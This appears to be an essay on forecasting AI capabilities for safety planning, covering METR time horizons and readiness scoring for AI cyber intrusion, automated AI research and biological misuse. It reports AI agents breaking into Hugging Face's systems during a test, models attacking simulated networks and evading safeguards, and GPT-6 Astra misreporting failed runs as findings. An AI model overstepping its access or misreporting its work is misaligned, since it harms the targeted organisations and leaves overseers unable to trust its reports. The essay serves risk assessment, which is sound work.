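The model starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling, *A*. It has made half of the possible gain when compute reaches *C*ₘ, and *B* sets how steeply it rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, *C*ₘ is 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1. It will reach 50% after 20,000 GPU-hours but only about 57% after 100,000.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000 and found that the results closely followed the forecast. A larger model also stayed close to its curve when they extended training from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that agreed to within about two percentage points.

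These are good forecasts under favorable conditions. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and most of the work was in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Each curve also applies to only one training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The researchers also found that a method that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one. A planner who knew a laboratory's curve could still be surprised if the laboratory changed its method.

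The forecasts also don't reach very far. Khatri and colleagues predicted runs two or three times as long as the data they had fitted. By comparison, they report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning in o3 as in its predecessor, o1. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit a year later. Forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the computing in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to hacking.

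*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also compares the curve with a simpler formula in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fit the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. But the simpler formula has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts higher performance than the curve does. A planner therefore can't tell from a close fit to past results whether the next tenfold increase in compute will bring a large gain or almost none.

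### The length of tasks

The best-known forecasts of AI ability use time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people attempt software tasks and uses the typical time of those who succeed as each task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it fits a curve to the results. In the original version, if *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

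log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*).

The 50% horizon is the length at which *p* is one half, or 2^(α/β) minutes.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the pace might have increased in 2024. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, so the choice of trend makes a large difference:

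| Doubling time | Time from one hour to eight | Date, if models reached one hour at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | October 2026 |
| 4 months | 12 months | January 2026 |
| 3.6 months | 11 months | Late November 2025 |

Measurements since then allow a rough test. In April 2025 METR added OpenAI's o3, whose horizon was about 110 minutes. From there, the horizon would have reached eight hours in July 2026 with a seven-month doubling time, or around the end of 2025 with a four-month doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026. The four-month forecast was close, and the seven-month forecast was about half a year too late. METR revised its set of tasks in between, so the comparison isn't exact.

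The standard advice is to use more years of data, which Farmer and Lafond found made forecasts more accurate. Here that advice would have favored the seven-month trend, which had five more years of data behind it but gave the worse forecast. AI progress seems to have changed pace, perhaps because companies began to train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027.

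Growth in the time horizon had not slowed by November 2026. METR published an update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

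The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a separate set of machine-learning problems.

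The horizons themselves are much less certain. Opus 4.6's 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler found that if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress.

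A doubling of task length may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 earlier tasks was for AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings may therefore have represented less progress than later ones, and the steps between readiness levels can be unequal in the same way.

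AI use within AI companies looks less advanced than the METR charts suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

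Some of that gap may come from how METR calculates 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that these horizons are about ten times too long because the method ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The rest may reflect the work itself. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also did poorly on some new tasks that required judgment. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

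Models have improved fastest on tasks whose results can be checked, so a planner should ask how closely a dangerous activity resembles those tasks. Much of hacking is close to them, because an intruder can clearly tell when a password works or an attack takes control of a program. Choosing which experiment to run in a biology laboratory is less like them.

METR has used its trend in safety assessments. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and treated the on-trend result as part of the case that the model was a low-risk improvement. This is a sensible use of a forecast, but the range was so wide that a model several months ahead of the trend could also have fallen inside it.

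### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March she thought the forecast was too low. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's result in November was at the top of her range and about 1.7 times her 24-hour forecast, an error of less than three months at the current pace of growth. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect one result in five to land above such a range, so this was a fairly good forecast that happened to be low.

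Cotra found it harder to score predictions about less measurable events. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she returned to her forecast that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a flurry of AI-proved theorems, she was at first convinced that the forecast was wrong, but when she checked, the result was more ambiguous.

Longer-range forecasts have had larger errors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews forecasts by Cotra and Tom Davidson of the resources available for training AI. Both were close on company spending and the price of computing, but they expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the predicted rate and 243-fold at the actual one.

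That pattern fits the distinction between engineering and research. Companies plan data centers years ahead and chipmakers publish product schedules, so forecasters could use those plans, but nobody had a schedule for new algorithms. The forecasts were worst where progress depended most on new ideas, although one pair of forecasters is too few to establish a rule.

Forecasters also sometimes err on the high side. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that scores many people's predictions, found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. People who expect dramatic change are more likely to publish a prediction, so this sample may not represent forecasters in general. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has also graded its own predictions. Of the 59 it made between 2018 and 2024, 31 came true, 8 partly did and 20 failed. Many concerned unlikely events, so 53%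 is not a poor score, but the predictions had no stated probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked.

Some forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. In April 2026, two people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for automated AI research to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after a measured acceleration that they called "very unexpected". Forecasters should revise their views when evidence changes, but a planner could not have built a schedule around these dates, because an 18-month revision is nearly as long as the 20 months Anthropic needed for its biological safeguards.

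### Smooth progress without a known route

The main objection to the forecast test is that overall progress can be smooth even if every step requires a new idea. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for nearly four decades. Engineers sustained that decline through repeated inventions, such as new insulating materials, transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip, and machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Someone in 1990 could have forecast the cost of a transistor in 2010 reasonably well without being able to explain how engineers would make it.

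Farmer and Lafond make a similar point about technology in general. Every technology has its own history, but their forecasting method works without information about it. An accurate trend therefore does not show that anyone knows how to achieve the predicted progress.

Progress can be smooth because it combines many advances. If a year's progress comes from *N* independent discoveries of similar size, and their number varies at random, progress typically varies by about 1 ÷ √*N*, which is 10% for 100 discoveries and 50% for four. A general measure such as METR's horizon may combine hundreds of improvements in data, training and tools. If a dangerous ability depends on a single discovery, other advances can't offset an early or late one, so the ability could arrive long before or long after the general trend suggests.

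The opposite case also occurs, where people know the route but can't predict the schedule or cost. American utilities have built working nuclear power stations since the 1950s, yet Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The James Webb Space Telescope had mature technology and still launched more than seven years late. All four combinations are possible:

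| | Forecasts held | Forecasts failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Known route** | GPT-4's training loss | Cost of US nuclear power |
| **Unknown route** | Cost of transistors, decades ahead | Hydrogen bomb before 1951 |

Accurate forecasts are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a known route. They are still good evidence that people can put bounds on what they don't know, which is one of the five tests for a defined engineering problem. They are much weaker evidence that someone has demonstrated the principle behind each step, which is another of the tests.

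How a team makes its forecast can provide some of that missing evidence. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by training smaller models with the same methods, and Khatri and colleagues did much the same for reinforcement learning. Because these forecasts come from experiments the team controls, their accuracy suggests that the team has a working method and knows how it behaves at a larger scale. An outsider, by contrast, can extend METR's trend without knowing how to build the next model.

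An accurate trend can give a safety planner some idea of when to prepare, even if nobody knows how the capability will be achieved. But it may mislead if the supply of new ideas changes. In early 2025, METR's seven-month doubling trend accurately summarized the previous six years, but anyone who relied on it would have expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks about half a year later than it did.

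The second premise, that the transition from research to engineering leaves observable evidence before the capability arrives, combines two claims. One is that an approaching capability leaves evidence, and the other is that the transition itself does. Broad AI abilities do leave evidence as they approach. In the past two years it has been good enough to forecast, to within several months, when AI would manage tasks of a given length, at least for checkable software tasks. Evidence of a specific dangerous ability is less dependable, because performance on individual tasks often doesn't follow a smooth trend. Neither kind of evidence reveals the transition, since a trend can look the same whether researchers are carrying out a plan or finding new ideas at a steady rate. The clearest evidence of a plan would be a record of accurate forecasts that a laboratory made from its own small experiments,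 but AI companies seldom publish such forecasts before a large run is finished.

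## Cyber intrusion, automated AI research and biological misuse examined

To score a dangerous AI capability, an assessor must first specify what the AI system has to do, against what target, and with how much human help. The assessor can then treat successive frontier models as one technology and give it a readiness level from 1 to 9. Bilbro's scale rates the difficulty of the remaining work from 1 (few changes needed) to 9 (outside all experience). Past forecasts show whether anyone could predict the pace of progress. Scoring the evidence available in December 2025 as well as in December 2026 shows how much a planner could have known a year ahead.

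### Cyber intrusion

By the end of 2025, AI models were strong at individual hacking skills. GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, while people made the main decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded. An assessor could therefore have put AI-assisted intrusion at level 7, since it had worked against real targets. Intrusion by AI without human help was at level 4, because models could perform the separate steps in isolated exercises but none had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

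In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had done it.

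AISI then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no intentionally planted route. Each model received a goal, administrative control of the research systems, and no instructions on how to reach it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

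| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost per run, someone could attack 1,000 networks like this one for about $168,000, so the cost of running the model would deter few serious attackers. That cost is also falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, did the same job for 61% less.

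The conditions favored the models in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. One standard Windows protection was also off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them.

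Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. Few organizations follow as many security practices as Zero Energy did, and the old, neglected equipment in a typical company often makes intrusion easier. AISI also noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

Zero Energy's most important gap is its lack of live defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evasion, which matters most when someone is watching, it scored 52%, against 51%, so Zero Energy left out the obstacle on which the models had improved least.

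These modest differences may also help explain how the results on Zero Energy could go from no successes to success on every attempt. As in the earlier example of an eight-step attack, small gains on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing all of them. An assessor who tracked the separate skills would therefore have seen that GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to success than its score of zero indicated.

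Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes clear limitations against hardened targets, and performance that declined when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period. The weakness on long tasks, which a planner might have taken for a serious obstacle, did not last until the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, worked for more than 40 hours in a typical successful run on Zero Energy.

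Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". This is compatible with AISI's results, because Irregular's main test uses current commercial products, while AISI built a network out of many products and settings, any of which could contain the weak point. The age of the flaws in a test also affects scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, notes that the model scored 100% on a public test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, so the lower score is probably a better guide to how the model would perform against an unfamiliar target.

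As of December 2026, unaided intrusion into some real networks is at level 7, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test earlier that year. Nobody intended that demonstration, but it took place in the operational environment. Intrusion into a hardened network where nobody responds is at level 6, though a strict assessor could argue for 5 because the disabled protection and the setup error removed some of the stress that a relevant environment should reproduce. Intrusion into a hardened network with alert defenders is at level 4, because the parts work but the published tests have not combined them.

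The remaining difficulty is about 2 for a hardened network without responders, because working systems exist and need only some changes. It is 4 or 5 for a network with alert defenders. That task resembles what models already do, but the evasion score has stayed near 52%, which suggests that developers may need more than one approach. In December 2025 an assessor would probably have rated the two cases 5 and 6.

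Some people foresaw the direction of progress. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High level. Two months later, it released the first model that it treated as High. The warning was useful, but it included no date and did not cover the Critical level. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI still placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

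The pace surprised even AISI. Two models had already exceeded its trend in May, and after the tests on Zero Energy, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This may be partly because tests take a long time to build. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, models become about twice as capable during five months of construction, so evaluators have to design tests for models that do not yet exist.

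Evaluators also have less time to run the tests once they are built. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that outside testers used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have five days. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published its findings on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

The first success on a weakly defended network therefore came about seven months before success on the hardest one. A planner who waited for that first success before starting a safeguard as slow as Anthropic's biological protections would finish in December 2027. To finish by November 2026, the planner would have had to start in March 2025, five months before GPT-5 was released.

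OpenAI's safeguards provide some of the missing time, because most people can use only the protected version of the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Attempts are not fully independent, and OpenAI restricts accounts it considers risky, so the real chance may be lower. An attack like the one on Zero Energy would also require hours of cooperation from the model, which is much more than a single answer.

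### Automated AI research

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to automate its own work, with an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first goal. A team with a defined engineering problem should be able to name a date a year ahead and meet it, and OpenAI appears to have done that. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern, and it had an interest in succeeding.

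OpenAI's later figures are more informative. Its *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that OpenAI staff give them without help from a person. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

One way to project such a rate is to follow the odds, meaning successes divided by failures, because these can keep growing at a steady pace while the rate itself levels off below 100%. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, a factor of about 2.9. If they keep growing that fast, the time needed to reach 90%, where the odds are 9, is

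7 × ln(9 ÷ 0.85) ÷ ln 2.9 ≈ 16 months,

or early 2028. Reaching 99% would take until about the middle of 2029. This rests on just two measurements, and the tasks are short compared with a research project. The tasks also change. Staff may hand over more difficult work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or they may get better at choosing work that suits an agent, which would exaggerate it.

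The average also conceals a wide spread. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. An assessor who applied the weakest-part rule would score the whole by the second kind of task. That would be too strict if people could keep doing the hard parts without slowing everything else, but they usually can't. If agents instantly did 46% of the work and people did the rest at their normal speed, research would go at most

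1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9

times as fast. At 90% the limit would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. Most of the possible acceleration thus comes from the last few tasks, which are also the ones that agents find hardest.

OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary. However, list prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, and heavy use does not necessarily mean faster progress.

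Tests outside the AI companies have produced less favorable results. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its own staff's work, such as planning a research project, analyzing data and designing a graphic. Its staff then graded the output by the standards they apply to each other. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts that score as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

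In one failure directly relevant to automated research, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these blanks as a major finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who makes this mistake can waste weeks of other people's work, and an automated laboratory might make it thousands of times before anyone noticed. The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at ones that required judgment.

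A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The two are about equal on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so a planner who relied on that index would have missed the 17-point gap. Models still tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

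The finding that no model met the standard calls for some caution, because Epoch had already removed a simple charting task from the test. It did so because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task once models can do it, models will always fall short on the tasks that remain. One Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own job in February 2026. The models failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

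People inside the companies are more confident. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, identified three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would create serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

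IFP judged that the claim about being close had empirical support, though with much uncertainty. It thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative arguments, but could not rule them out. The letter offers no specific evidence for any of the three. Its signatories see unpublished results, though many of them would have learned about progress at only one company. The letter is hard to dismiss as advertising, because they were asking for a way to slow their own employers.

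IFP cites evidence from Anthropic, whose models achieved an improvement of 97% on an open problem in AI safety in about the time that two human researchers took to achieve 23%. The models had to propose and test hypotheses, so this is a small demonstration of the whole research cycle. But it covers only one problem, which had a score that showed whether an idea had worked, and two people are a weak baseline. Choosing a worthwhile problem, which IFP calls part of "research taste", is harder to test.

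It is also unclear whether partial automation has made AI improve faster. IFP notes that Anthropic's measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August. Both findings could be right if Anthropic had pulled ahead on the skills it measured.

A year earlier, an assessor would have had a good forecast of one component. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) extended METR's trend in time horizons and projected that agents might finish week-long software tasks by early 2027. METR's results show that they did so by November 2026, a few months early. Forecasts of full automation differ much more. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028, while a simple METR model cited by IFP puts the automation of over 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. IFP still described horizons as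 doubling about every seven months, twice as long as METR's latest estimate, and a forecast based on that slower trend would tend to predict dates that are too late.

The same assessor would have had little evidence about judgment and originality. Most of the experts AISI interviewed for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* saw a lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. They noted that agents built to write papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. AI systems have since proved new theorems, so this shortcoming no longer applies to every field. But Epoch still found recycled ideas in November 2026, possibly because a computer can't check a research plan the way it can check a mathematical proof.

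On the evidence of late 2025, full automation of AI research was at level 3, with some critical functions shown to work separately. Its difficulty was about 7, because it resembled past work in only some critical areas. By December 2026 it has reached level 4, or level 5 for an assessor who gives weight to Anthropic's experiment. Routine parts of the work, such as monitoring training runs, are far above that. The remaining difficulty is about 5. Developers have methods that keep improving the weak parts, but they haven't yet shown that those methods will bring judgment up to a professional standard.

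The goal also needs a better definition, and Clymer and colleagues proposed one that a company could apply. Agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving them up than by dismissing half its researchers and software engineers. OpenAI's managers could make a reasonable estimate of whether the company has reached this threshold, though its success rates do not establish the answer.

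Clymer and colleagues expected the increasing automation of research, unlike a sudden jump in hacking ability, to be visible to the companies themselves. They also wrote that most safety measures take more than two years to prepare. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. If the company meets it, a two-year program that starts now, in December 2026, would finish about nine months too late.

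### Biological misuse

AI models outscored specialists on questions about biological laboratory work before anyone had shown that the models could help a beginner do that work. In April 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the Center for AI Safety published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models' advice on failed experiments was up to 90% better than advice from people with doctorates.

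A randomized trial gave a very different impression. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit research group, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use the internet and the AI models of the time, while others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stood in for the practical skills of concern. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

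Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The result is compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of the success rate. It does rule out a simple reading of the expert tests, that a model that outperforms virologists gives its user a virologist's abilities.

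Much of the gap comes from what the tests leave out. A beginner who receives correct advice still has to understand it, notice when something has gone wrong, describe the problem accurately and have the manual skill to fix it. Experts learn much of this through practice and may never write it down. Suppose a project needs both a sound plan and competent physical work, and a beginner has a 5% chance of doing the physical work correctly. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 30% to 90%, the chance of success rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. A company might emphasize that most attempts would still fail, but a safety planner should care that the danger has tripled.

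Of the three cases, a model's score measures the least of the whole task in biological misuse. On Zero Energy, the model carried out the intrusion itself against an imitation of a real target. In AI research, staff can run the code an agent writes. Biological tests mostly grade written answers, but the dangerous work happens later, in a laboratory, and is done by someone whose skill the test did not measure. Evaluators cannot lawfully or ethically test that final step, so they have to use harmless substitutes and judge how closely these resemble it.

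IFP cites research in which AI models designed working viral genomes. In the best-known case, which scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced in September 2025, a specialized biological model designed viruses that infect only bacteria, and experienced scientists built and tested them. The result shows what experts can do with such a tool, so it is relevant to the thresholds that cover expert users. Planners can learn little from it about beginners, and reading it more broadly could overstate readiness.

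Company evaluations have mostly been inconclusive. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm. Anthropic had activated its own protections two months earlier for a similar reason. Bengio and colleagues found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help.

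The readiness level for helping a beginner through the whole task is therefore 3 or 4, depending on how much weight the assessor gives the small gains on individual tasks. An assessor in December 2025 would have chosen about the same level, since the question tests were already public and physical evidence was scarce. The level has hardly changed because nobody has repeated the physical test with current models, so it isn't evidence that the danger has hardly changed. The models in the trial were more than a year old by December 2026, and models can change a lot in less time than that. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were only months apart, and their results on Zero Energy were completely different.

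Researchers cannot put a useful number on the remaining difficulty. Bilbro's scale depends on what the developers have done before, but the people who would have to complete this task are unknown, and their skills matter more than the model's. The same work might be a 3 for a trained biologist and an 8 for a beginner. There is also no forecast to check, because researchers can extrapolate scores on written questions but cannot establish a trend from one trial of physical work.

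Even so, companies prepared for this capability earliest. Anthropic had its protections in place before the Active Site trial recruited anyone, and neither company waited for a demonstration. Given the possible number of deaths, a planner who acts once the probability of danger passes 10% could justify not waiting, without settling whether the right level was 3 or 4. Requiring level 6 first, as the Pentagon's main gate does, would have left the models without those protections.

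The scores for all three capabilities are judgments, and another assessor could reasonably move most of them by a level:

| Capability | Readiness, Dec 2025 | Readiness, Dec 2026 | Remaining difficulty, Dec 2025 | Remaining difficulty, Dec 2026 | Forecast test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided intrusion into some real networks | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | Partly passed: OpenAI expected High-level models, without a date |
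| Unaided intrusion into a hardened network, nobody responding | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Failed: AISI expected its test to last much longer |
| Unaided intrusion into a hardened network, alert defenders | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4–5 | Not yet testable |
| Full automation of AI research | 3 | 4–5 | 7 | 5 | Partly passed: good for task length, but dates for full automation differ by years |
| Helping a beginner make a biological weapon | 3–4 | 3–4 | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Not testable: only one trial of physical work |

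## Signposts for AI safety planning

In 2026, about seven months passed between the first AI success on a weakly defended test network and success on AISI's hardest one. Planners can use such an interval only if they have already decided which events to watch for and how to respond to them. Strategic planners call these events signposts.

### Assumption-based planning

Signposts are part of assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which produced one detailed future that might never arrive. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and ask what could plausibly break each one. They then choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show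 when an assumption is becoming more or less safe. They also choose shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) illustrates the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. A morning forecast of rain is a signpost. Repairing an unreliable car is a shaping action, and asking in advance to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action.

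The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when it was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The investment relied on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of Europe's oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners thought Europe would drop the limit only if Soviet politics loosened, so they identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Shell had hedged by working to cut the platform's cost and by not buying oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

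The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios. One success told afterward is weak evidence for a method. Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many surprises assumption-based planning has prevented.

Suppose a government plans to have better network defenses by the end of 2028 and assumes that no AI model will be able to break into an alert, well-defended network before then. A signpost would be an event that makes this assumption much less safe. Training more defenders would be a shaping action, and making sure hospitals can work without their computers would be a hedging action.

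### Thresholds, forecasts and warning indicators

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must respond. The tripwires in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) are abilities that could themselves lead to a catastrophe. A signpost should appear while the danger is still some way off, and it could be something other than an ability, such as a change in how a company spends its money. Companies mostly watch abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google's framework 50% for how it tracks risk and recommended that the company monitor other indicators too.

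A signpost is an event that should change a forecast of when something will happen or how likely it is. People can agree on a signpost even if their forecasts differ by decades.

Intelligence agencies watch for warning indicators, which Grabo (2002) defines in *Anticipating Surprise* as steps that an adversary should or may take to prepare for hostilities, such as calling up reservists. An AI capability may appear without such preparations, because it can emerge from general training without anyone deciding to create it.

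The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes a technique called "Indicators or Signposts of Change," in which analysts list the events they would expect under each competing hypothesis, then regularly check which have occurred. The method works only if the lists differ. If planners would expect another record benchmark score whether or not a capability is near, that score would not help them decide between the two.

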